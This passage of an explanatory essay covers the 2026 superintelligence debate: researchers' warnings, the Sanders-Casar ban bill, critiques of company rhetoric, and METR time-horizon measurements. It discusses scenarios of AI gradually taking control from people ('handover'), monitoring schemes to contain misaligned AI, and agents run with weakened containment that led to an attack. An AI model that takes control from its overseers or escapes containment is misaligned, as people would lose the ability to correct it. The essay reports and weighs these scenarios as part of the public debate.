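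Some people who share the worry object mainly to the book's tone. Astral Codex Ten describes a split between "incrementalists", who think moderate language keeps governments and companies listening, and MIRI, which thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and would respond to a blunt case. Each side believes its own message is both true and better publicity.

### Warnings from inside Anthropic

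On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, adding that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He asked whether researchers wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He thought preventing a global race might require costly measures such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

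The posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from making its technology sound powerful, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to win would do later.

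Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Joe Benton, another researcher who had recently quit Anthropic, told Reuters that there is "no way to oversee them at the scale at which we're training them", in a report that the Cyprus Mail republished.

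Hubinger's 10% is one well-informed person's judgment. It can't be calculated from past cases, the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire, because there are no past cases of superintelligence. Other well-informed people give very different figures. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times reporter that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him, according to an excerpt that Currier (2025) reposted. Huang's figure is zero, though only for the years to 2030. These estimates cover different periods and slightly different events, so averaging them would be meaningless.

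Such a figure can still show what follows from a person's beliefs. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year, which is more than the 0.75% of people who die each year from everything else. Someone who believes this should consider AI at least as urgent as all of medicine. But they need not want a ban, and Hubinger gave his estimate while working at a frontier company. A ban makes sense only if it would lower the risk, or at least allow time for something that would.

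### The statement and the bill

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted until two conditions are met. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the first as "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The second is strong public support for building it.

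The statement's early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's website for the statement. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reported that in the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Campaigners chose the question, so the exact figure is somewhat suspect, but a 59-point gap is very large.

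The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus. If a tenth of them can block a consensus, the prohibition may never end. The statement is short enough that Hinton and Bannon could both sign it, but a law would have to be more specific.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to their release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause work on "advanced AI" until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, have dangerous abilities removed, and supervise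 the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, which the release compares to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement and the use of AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

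The sponsors have described the bill's definition of superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says it includes any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached AGI, this wording would arguably outlaw GPT-6 Astra. The sponsors' release says the definition covers systems that exceed people across most domains. Most people in the field mean much more than that by superintelligence, so under either wording the bill would permanently ban much of what others call AGI.

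A system would also count as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity. Nobody can test this directly, so the department would have to infer it from lesser abilities. Westover and Sheffield's objection to case-by-case approval therefore also applies to this ban. The sponsors could reply that a ban at least errs on the side of safety, but an official still has to decide which systems it covers.

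Employees of frontier AI companies endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The day before Sanders introduced it, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Trump probably did not mean the same thing by the word as Sanders does, since he also wanted official documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" sounds fake.

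### Why even aligned superintelligence may be a mistake

Some prohibitionists would not build a superintelligence even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about the first step and developers learn to build one that wants what people want. They think people would still lose any real control over their future. By November 2026, AI researchers and executives were arguing about this prospect, which they called "handover".

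Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, explained how people could stop running the economy without anybody choosing it. In *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI lecture that gives only his own views, he imagined a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the money better than people can. Human involvement would only slow it down. If one company waits a day for a manager to approve each contract and its rival's AI signs in a minute, the first company will lose business until it drops the manager. Every owner may want to keep people in charge and still have to remove them to compete. Ball thought people might then benefit tremendously or become irrelevant, but they would no longer run the economy in either case.

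A law could require the manager's signature, but it couldn't give the manager much real control over the decision. *Types of Handoff to AIs* cites a fictional scenario in which an aligned superintelligence obeys a human committee but makes almost all the important decisions itself. The committee can refuse a proposal but has no better one to offer. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* wrote that institutions can continue to exist formally while losing the competence to take back control. A finance ministry that has spent twenty years approving an AI's budgets, for instance, may no longer employ anyone who can write one.

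Hardly any company leader defends handing control to AI. Altman and Brockman said they strongly disagreed with doing so gradually, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control. When Axios reported that rival executives attributed the idea of a handover to Anthropic, Amodei called the charge absurd. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which its advocates have always defended as more efficient, and said that legitimacy matters more than efficiency. He distinguished rule by AI from letting an AI design a drug or write a program, which he often favours.

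In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz thought the denial matched Amodei's earlier statements, but wrote that nobody had explained how to avoid a handover once superintelligence exists. He thought Boaz Barak had come closest. Barak would use monitoring and aligned AI systems to hold misaligned ones below a dangerous level, but this requires a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak didn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concluded that not building superintelligence is the only way to avoid a handover that isn't at least as bad as the handover itself.

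This conclusion follows only if human control is worth keeping. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. On this view, keeping people in charge would lock in today's mistakes. But people would then be unable to overrule an AI that reached a conclusion they found monstrous, so they would have to be very sure of its reasoning before giving up that power.

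Ball's mechanism poses a harder problem for supporters of a ban because it doesn't require superintelligence. An AI that is only somewhat better than a human manager, but much faster, could replace the manager. A ban on superintelligence in the usual sense might apply too late to prevent this, although the Sanders and Casar bill might apply in time because its threshold is lower.

### Objections to a ban

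OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance. MIRI replies that governments could agree on something more limited, and has published a draft international agreement. Enforcing such an agreement would depend mostly on whether inspectors could find the chips. Most people would count nuclear treaties as a partial success because they have kept the weapons to a handful of countries. But if MIRI is right that anyone's superintelligence would kill everyone, a ban would have to stop every project. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and would have governments destroy a rogue data centre if its owners refused to shut it down. That policy risks war, and the risk is worth taking only if superintelligence is about as dangerous as they believe.

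A ban would also give up any benefits superintelligence could bring, including the lives it might save. OpenAI considers those benefits too great for society to stop work forever. The Future of Life Institute replies that ordinary AI tools could still provide many of them, and that the prohibition in its statement could be lifted. The strength of this reply depends on whether narrower systems can find most of the cures or the hardest diseases need a superintelligence. The reply also defends the statement better than it defends the bill, because the bill's ban is permanent and its pause would hold back some of the ordinary tools too.

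Another worry is that a ban rewards whoever breaks it. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day Coxon resigned, and Amodei has a similar fear about authoritarian states. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, but its pause at home would begin immediately, before any other country had agreed to anything.

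Yudkowsky and Soares argue, more radically, that a country would gain nothing by cheating on a ban, because a Chinese superintelligence would kill the Chinese too. The handover argument leads to a milder version, in which a government that builds superintelligence to gain power ends up without any. If either is right, a country should want to stop even if its rivals don't, because joining the race only adds another chance of disaster. But a government that believes it can align and control a superintelligence still has a reason to cheat, so supporters of a ban would have to persuade the Chinese government as well as the American one.

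## The case that talk of superintelligence serves the companies

People who want to ban superintelligence mostly accept the companies' account of how powerful AI could become. Other critics think that account is wrong. They consider AI an important but fairly ordinary technology, and superintelligence far off or impossible. Often in the same article, they also argue that the account brings the companies money and authority.

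Either claim can be true without the other. Talking about superintelligence could make an executive rich even if it really were five years away, and an executive could sincerely believe what they say about it and be completely wrong.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case that AI is being misdescribed. They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, can be far from trivial and still be a normal technology, one that people will adopt gradually and can stay in control of. Researchers may invent a better method in months, but companies then have to build products with it and customers have to change how they work, which can take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, and the large gains came decades later, once owners had redesigned their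 buildings and the work done in them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence by itself gives a system power. An AI that drafts excellent contracts can't sign one unless somebody lets it. They would control AI much as engineers control other dangerous machinery, with audits, monitoring and limits on what it may do alone.

This is a good reason to expect most of the economy to change slowly, but a weaker one where nobody has to wait for customers. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it's ready. And if Dean Ball is right about competition, companies under pressure will let the AI sign.

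Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun doubt the method behind today's models. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the US Senate in May 2023 that AGI was not that close "despite all of the media hype", a remark quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks that models trained mainly on text don't learn how the physical world works and can't plan well enough to reach human-level intelligence. He expects other kinds of AI to reach it eventually, so he disagrees with the companies about how and when it will happen.

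The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a response to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that AI could kill billions of people. He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" because it lets people predict superintelligence without explaining how to build it, by saying the models will work that out. This is a reasonable complaint about the argument, but whether AI is speeding up AI research has to be measured. One of his readers replied that scores on a hard reasoning test had risen fast in 2026.

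Newport also argues that belief in superintelligence does damage even if the belief is false. Millions of software developers use AI agents with few problems, he wrote. But in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, he argued, OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them with poor containment because it wanted to pass a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

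Newport acknowledged that OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing may have played a part. But the more he talked to people connected to these companies, the more he thought that belief drives their irresponsible behaviour. He thinks they are wrong about AI but largely sincere. If so, fines may restrain them less than they would a company that just wants money, because someone who thinks humanity's fate depends on winning may simply pay.

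He doesn't want to stop AI research. He noted that the systems that predict how proteins fold, beat people at games and drive cars have little to do with large language models, so slowing OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't affect most of that work.

Some of the damage may also be hard to undo. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compared the promises of superintelligence to those he had heard as a longtime supporter of fusion energy. He wrote that people could normally wait 18 months, see the prediction fail and move on, but that by then governments and investors will have shifted money from clean energy to a dirty grid, and from education to teaching by chatbot. Some people argue that climate change can wait because superintelligence will solve it.

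That last argument is bad even if superintelligence is likely. Someone who gives it a 70% chance of arriving in time to fix the climate still has to prepare for the 30% chance that it doesn't. Donovan's broader charge is harder to assess, because he didn't estimate how much of the damage comes from talk of superintelligence rather than ordinary politics. He also dismissed language models as "bad at math", a criticism that no longer holds up well.

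### Two studies of the companies' rhetoric

Emilio Barkett, a researcher at Columbia University, asked how the companies' leaders make their claims sound authoritative. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The method was critical discourse analysis, which means reading closely for what a text includes, leaves out and takes for granted, and relating those choices to the writer's position. Barkett chose two essays of the same kind, published within weeks of each other by the heads of rival companies, and found four moves in both:

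- **The writer disowns hype and then engages in it.** Amodei complained about AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicted a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness.
- **AI becomes the next stage of history.** Altman ran from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age", and reduced decades of rival research programmes and investment decisions to "deep learning worked".
- **Risks come up but change nothing.** Altman conceded that the story won't be entirely positive, and in the same sentence called the upside tremendous.
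- **The company seems indispensable without advertising itself.** Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" can mean either humanity or the company.

Altman's essay is short and confident, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett argues that if these moves were only marketing, rivals with such different styles would have diverged more, so something about the companies' position must also push their leaders to make them.

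As Barkett acknowledges, this method can't show how readers responded, so it can't show that the essays gave anyone authority. It also can't show that the essays are wrong, since a sentence that makes AI sound inevitable may be true. And with only two essays and no comparison, it can't rule out that the genre explains the similarities, because optimistic essays by people who don't run AI companies might make the first three moves too.

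Barkett also criticizes Amodei sharply. The paper treats a concession as real if it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's list of bottlenecks meets that test at least partly, because it is his reason for predicting change over years instead of days. Barkett adds that the essays don't allow for AI developing at a different pace. Two years later, both men called for slower development.

Belsunces Gonçalves, of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, used a broader range of material, including essays, interviews, manifestos and testimony by prominent figures in the AGI debate. Belsunces Gonçalves defines "deep hype" as promises so grand and distant that nobody can check them yet, which keeps attention and investment coming. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product soon arrives or disappoints. The paper describes nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: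 what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and what it will earn. The others concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

Because AGI is vaguely defined, people with incompatible hopes for it can all invest in it. Being vague about its effects can also create a market for other products. Altman, for example, co-founded Worldcoin, which offers a system of identity and payments for a world transformed by AI, so one of his companies sells a remedy for changes that another is trying to bring about.

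The paper is theoretical, and its evidence is weaker than Barkett's. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't explain how the statements were chosen, and used ChatGPT to help find some of the sources. The paper calls the feasibility of AGI controversial but later treats AGI as infeasible, so it isn't evidence that AGI is a fiction. It also says the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause came six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May. And it puts Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, in the same "cyberlibertarian" camp as people who oppose regulation, so its theory doesn't explain much about either position.

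The idea of deep hype is still useful for identifying which promises deserve suspicion. People could check Altman's claim that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 because it had a date, but nobody can say when to check the claim that AGI will elevate humanity.

### How promises and warnings work together

A company can make its promises about AI more persuasive by also warning that AI could kill everyone. If it only promised great benefits, people might ask why it should be the one to build AI, and if it only warned of disaster, they might ask why anyone should. Once people hear both claims and also believe that nobody can stop AI, the answer to both questions is that somebody capable and responsible had better build it first, because it is coming anyway and could be wonderful or terrible.

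Amodei wrote in one sentence of his November essay, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that stopping AI is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that he believes it can be built safely. Each of these claims may be true, but together they imply that Anthropic has a duty to continue building AI.

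Quartz wrote that his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers also read as "a positioning statement". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was harsher in 2025, calling Anthropic's warnings fear-mongering in the service of regulatory capture, according to UA.News.

Critics on the left worry more about distraction. El Louadi quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who said that three or four companies were gathering unprecedented power while the public discussed science fiction. He argues that fear of superintelligence diverts money from work on present harms, makes the largest companies look like the only credible experts on safety, and persuades people to accept lost jobs and surveillance as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He doesn't measure any of these effects. Attention to one danger can also help with another. For example, Sanders, who has campaigned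 against concentrated wealth for decades, introduced the bill to ban superintelligence.

The biggest objection to the charge of self-interest is that companies usually play down the dangers of their products. Tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer. A company that says its technology might cause a catastrophe invites regulation, lawsuits and resignations. Critics can reply that warning that somebody's future AI could be catastrophic does a company little harm and makes its technology sound powerful, while saying that the model it sells today is unsafe would drive customers away. So a warning is less plausible as advertising the more specific it is and the closer it comes to the company's own current products.

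### What the companies stand to gain

The sums are large enough to influence what people say. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, partly to pay for research on AGI, at a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026).

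Anthropic's share price also depends on investors expecting extraordinary growth. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* summarised an analysis that found the price in early December made sense only if revenue grew to roughly $1 trillion a year within a decade. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its revenue would have to grow about fifteenfold from that rate. Investors have little reason to pay that price if they think AI is just a useful office tool, but they may consider it cheap if they expect AI to do much of the world's work. The company therefore has a strong financial interest in the acceleration narrative, whether or not its leaders think about the share price when they write.

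On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model, and Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9%. A sceptic could conclude that even a safety warning makes the company money. The share prices come from *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article for investors, and from a Reuters report in cash.ch's *Anthropic plant KI-Labor*.

| Date (2026) | Price of one Anthropic share |
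|---|---|
| 19 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, highest | $115.10 |
| 25 November, lowest | $73.85 |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 |
| 30 November, open | $96.71 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |

The rise on 30 November added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value, which reached nearly $1.42 trillion. But the essay coincided with other news. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors were also speculating about strong November revenue and an announcement on encryption. The shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* listed the delay itself as bad news for the shares.

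Another German article, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), suggested that investors may expect a cautious company to fare better with regulators, but concluded that outsiders can't tell what caused the rise. The rise shows that a company can announce a six-week delay without frightening investors. It doesn't show that the announcement pleased them, let alone that Amodei made it to please them.

One sale counts slightly against that suspicion. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares on Friday 27 November at an average of $90.60. The shares would have sold for about $13 million more at Monday's closing price. An executive who expected the essay to lift the share price would have had reason to wait, although executives often schedule their sales well in advance.

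### Evidence that the warnings are sincere

Warnings about superintelligence are older than the AI companies. El Louadi, who rejects the warnings, traces the argument to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI began. Good wrote that the first machine far more intelligent than people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He had no company to promote when he combined this promise with a warning. The companies therefore didn't invent the combination to raise money, though they may have found it useful.

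Many of the people who now make the warnings most forcefully oppose the companies, which suggests that the warnings are not only advertising. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, and Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

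Someone who gives up shares to resign, as Coxon did, is probably sincere, but sincerity isn't independent evidence that the warning is right. AI companies attract people who already think superintelligence is possible, and skeptics are unlikely to apply. Worry among a thousand employees may therefore be weaker evidence about AI than worry among a thousand randomly chosen researchers, though it does count against the theory that everyone is pretending.

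Anthropic also put itself at some disadvantage when it delayed its next model. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. According to WPXI, Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the delay cost, but outsiders can estimate an upper limit. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Suppose that growth continued and came entirely from new models, and that the delay set every later model back by six weeks. Revenue would then be about 16% lower than it would have been without the delay. The real cost is probably far smaller, because Anthropic can keep winning customers for its existing models and continue its smaller-scale research.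 The delay also postpones the expense of the training run.

The delay may not have been entirely news, either. Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document it gave investors before the listing, disclosed that the company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If this was part of the same delay, Amodei's essay gave a public-spirited account of something investors could already have read about. The prospectus also warned that safety measures might slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic sacrificed anything, but the prospectus is less flattering to the company than Amodei's essay, which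 was addressed to humanity.

Barkett wants more documents like that and proposes settings in which AI companies would have to acknowledge their interests instead of presenting them as the course of history. This would help readers judge the companies' advice whichever side is right about superintelligence.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is near, and an independent expert then says it is. If the expert would say this 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the reader should raise the estimate to 50%. If the speaker instead runs an AI company, and would say it 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, the reader should raise the estimate only to about 21%.

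The executive's motive makes the statement almost worthless as evidence, but it is no reason to lower the estimate below 20%. The estimate should fall only if executives are more likely to say superintelligence is near when it isn't than when it is. Critics who show that a company profits from its predictions give people a reason to ignore them. To show that the predictions are false, critics still need arguments about the technology, such as LeCun's or those of Narayanan and Kapoor.

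Sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to large language models, so he benefits if investors believe such models are a dead end, though that doesn't make him wrong.

People deal all the time with claims that benefit whoever makes them. Every drug company profits if patients believe its new medicine works, and some of those medicines do work. Regulators require a trial rather than judging the medicine by the company's motives.

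## Whether progress is as fast as the companies say

The closest thing to a rigorous test of the companies' claims is to compare their dated forecasts with what happened. Musk's is the easiest to check. In March 2024, he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by 2025. At the end of 2025, one of the strongest models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, it had about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person five hours and twenty minutes. Experienced programmers regularly finish much longer jobs.

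Altman's forecast that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 was partly right, since many software developers adopted them. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in March 2026 the company's own agents could complete only 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves, a rate few employers would accept from a person.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. Fourteen months later, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote just over 80% of the company's own merged code. He missed both dates even at the company where his forecast was most likely to come true. But he was right about the direction, and much closer than someone who expected no change, because Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February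 2025.

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had one. It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, under human direction. That direction matters a lot, because in October OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. OpenAI set the target, chose the measurements and judged the result itself.

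Outside forecasters have done no better. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments that AI would handle eight-hour programming tasks by that August. GPT-5, released that month, could handle tasks of a little over two hours. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress by a lot. For example, its panel's forecasts for hard coding problems had been too cautious.

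| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025: first agents might join the workforce | 2025 | Partly met |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that work out novel insights | 2026 | Met, in mathematics |
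| OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Greenblatt: a case for eight-hour tasks | August 2025 | Too fast |
| Greenblatt: AI speeds up research 1.15 to 1.3 times | 2026 | Too slow, at least for Anthropic |
| Forecasters, November 2026: proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 | Too slow by nine years |

The executives' predictions about ordinary work, such as holding a job or writing all of a company's code, were mostly too early. The sceptics and expert panels mostly expected AI to take longer than it did to solve problems with a checkable answer. Measurements of AI show the same difference between the two kinds of task.

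### What the time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the most quoted evidence that AI is advancing quickly. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, and the length is how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It times them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results, which has roughly this form:

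$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and if $\beta$ is 1, it is a quarter as long.

A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do half of all two-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are nearly all technical, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The people METR times also start each task without prior context, and somebody who already knew the code would be faster. Even among METR's tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

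The speed of progress is usually measured by how long the horizon takes to double. METR published the following doubling times in January 2026, when it replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a revised set of 228.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days becomes 3.6 times as long in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days becomes 17 times as long. Greenblatt used about 210 days for the historical rate, which widens the range further.

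Part of the difference comes from the tasks. On the revised set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This made the trend line steeper, even though none of the models had changed. But the doubling time also shrinks down the column for the original tasks, so the new tasks can't be the whole explanation. Progress on this kind of work seems to have sped up around 2024, although the estimate since then depends on only a few models.

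METR warns that estimates above 16 hours from these tasks are unreliable. The revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of them and estimated the rest. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than those tasks, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. The uncertainty was already large at shorter lengths. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729.

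*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling times are much more reliable than the horizons. Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could make a horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This makes sense because if METR overestimates all the human times by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the ratio between any two models stays the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would affect the doubling time more. If METR hired better people for harder tasks, for example, it would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical expert, and therefore how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more of METR's data.

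On 20 November 2026, METR published an update based on much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a report by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Astra came out a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. Over that period, a doubling time of 196 days would give Astra a horizon of about 15 hours, 3.6 months would give 32 hours, and 89 days would give 48. A work week is about 40 hours, which fits the faster trends and is hard to reconcile with the slowest. This is only a rough check, because the tasks changed between the two measurements.

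The update also tested the models on work that requires judgment, and they did badly. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier when a computer can check them immediately than when it takes a year to find out whether an idea was good.

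### An index and a finished test

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, so it can compare models that took different tests. It estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That rate is about 17% higher, but it comes from a different version of the index and covers a different period. The index is therefore good evidence that progress is fast, but much weaker evidence that it is getting faster.

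AI models also outgrow the tests used to measure their progress. Epoch's FrontierMath has a top tier of problems hard enough to occupy research mathematicians. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those two results, Epoch corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43, but that can't explain a jump of this size.

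### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Two months later, AI helped with a problem that had no known answer. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Some of these points are the negative even integers, and the hypothesis is that all the others are complex numbers whose real part is exactly one half. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as mathematicians had hoped.

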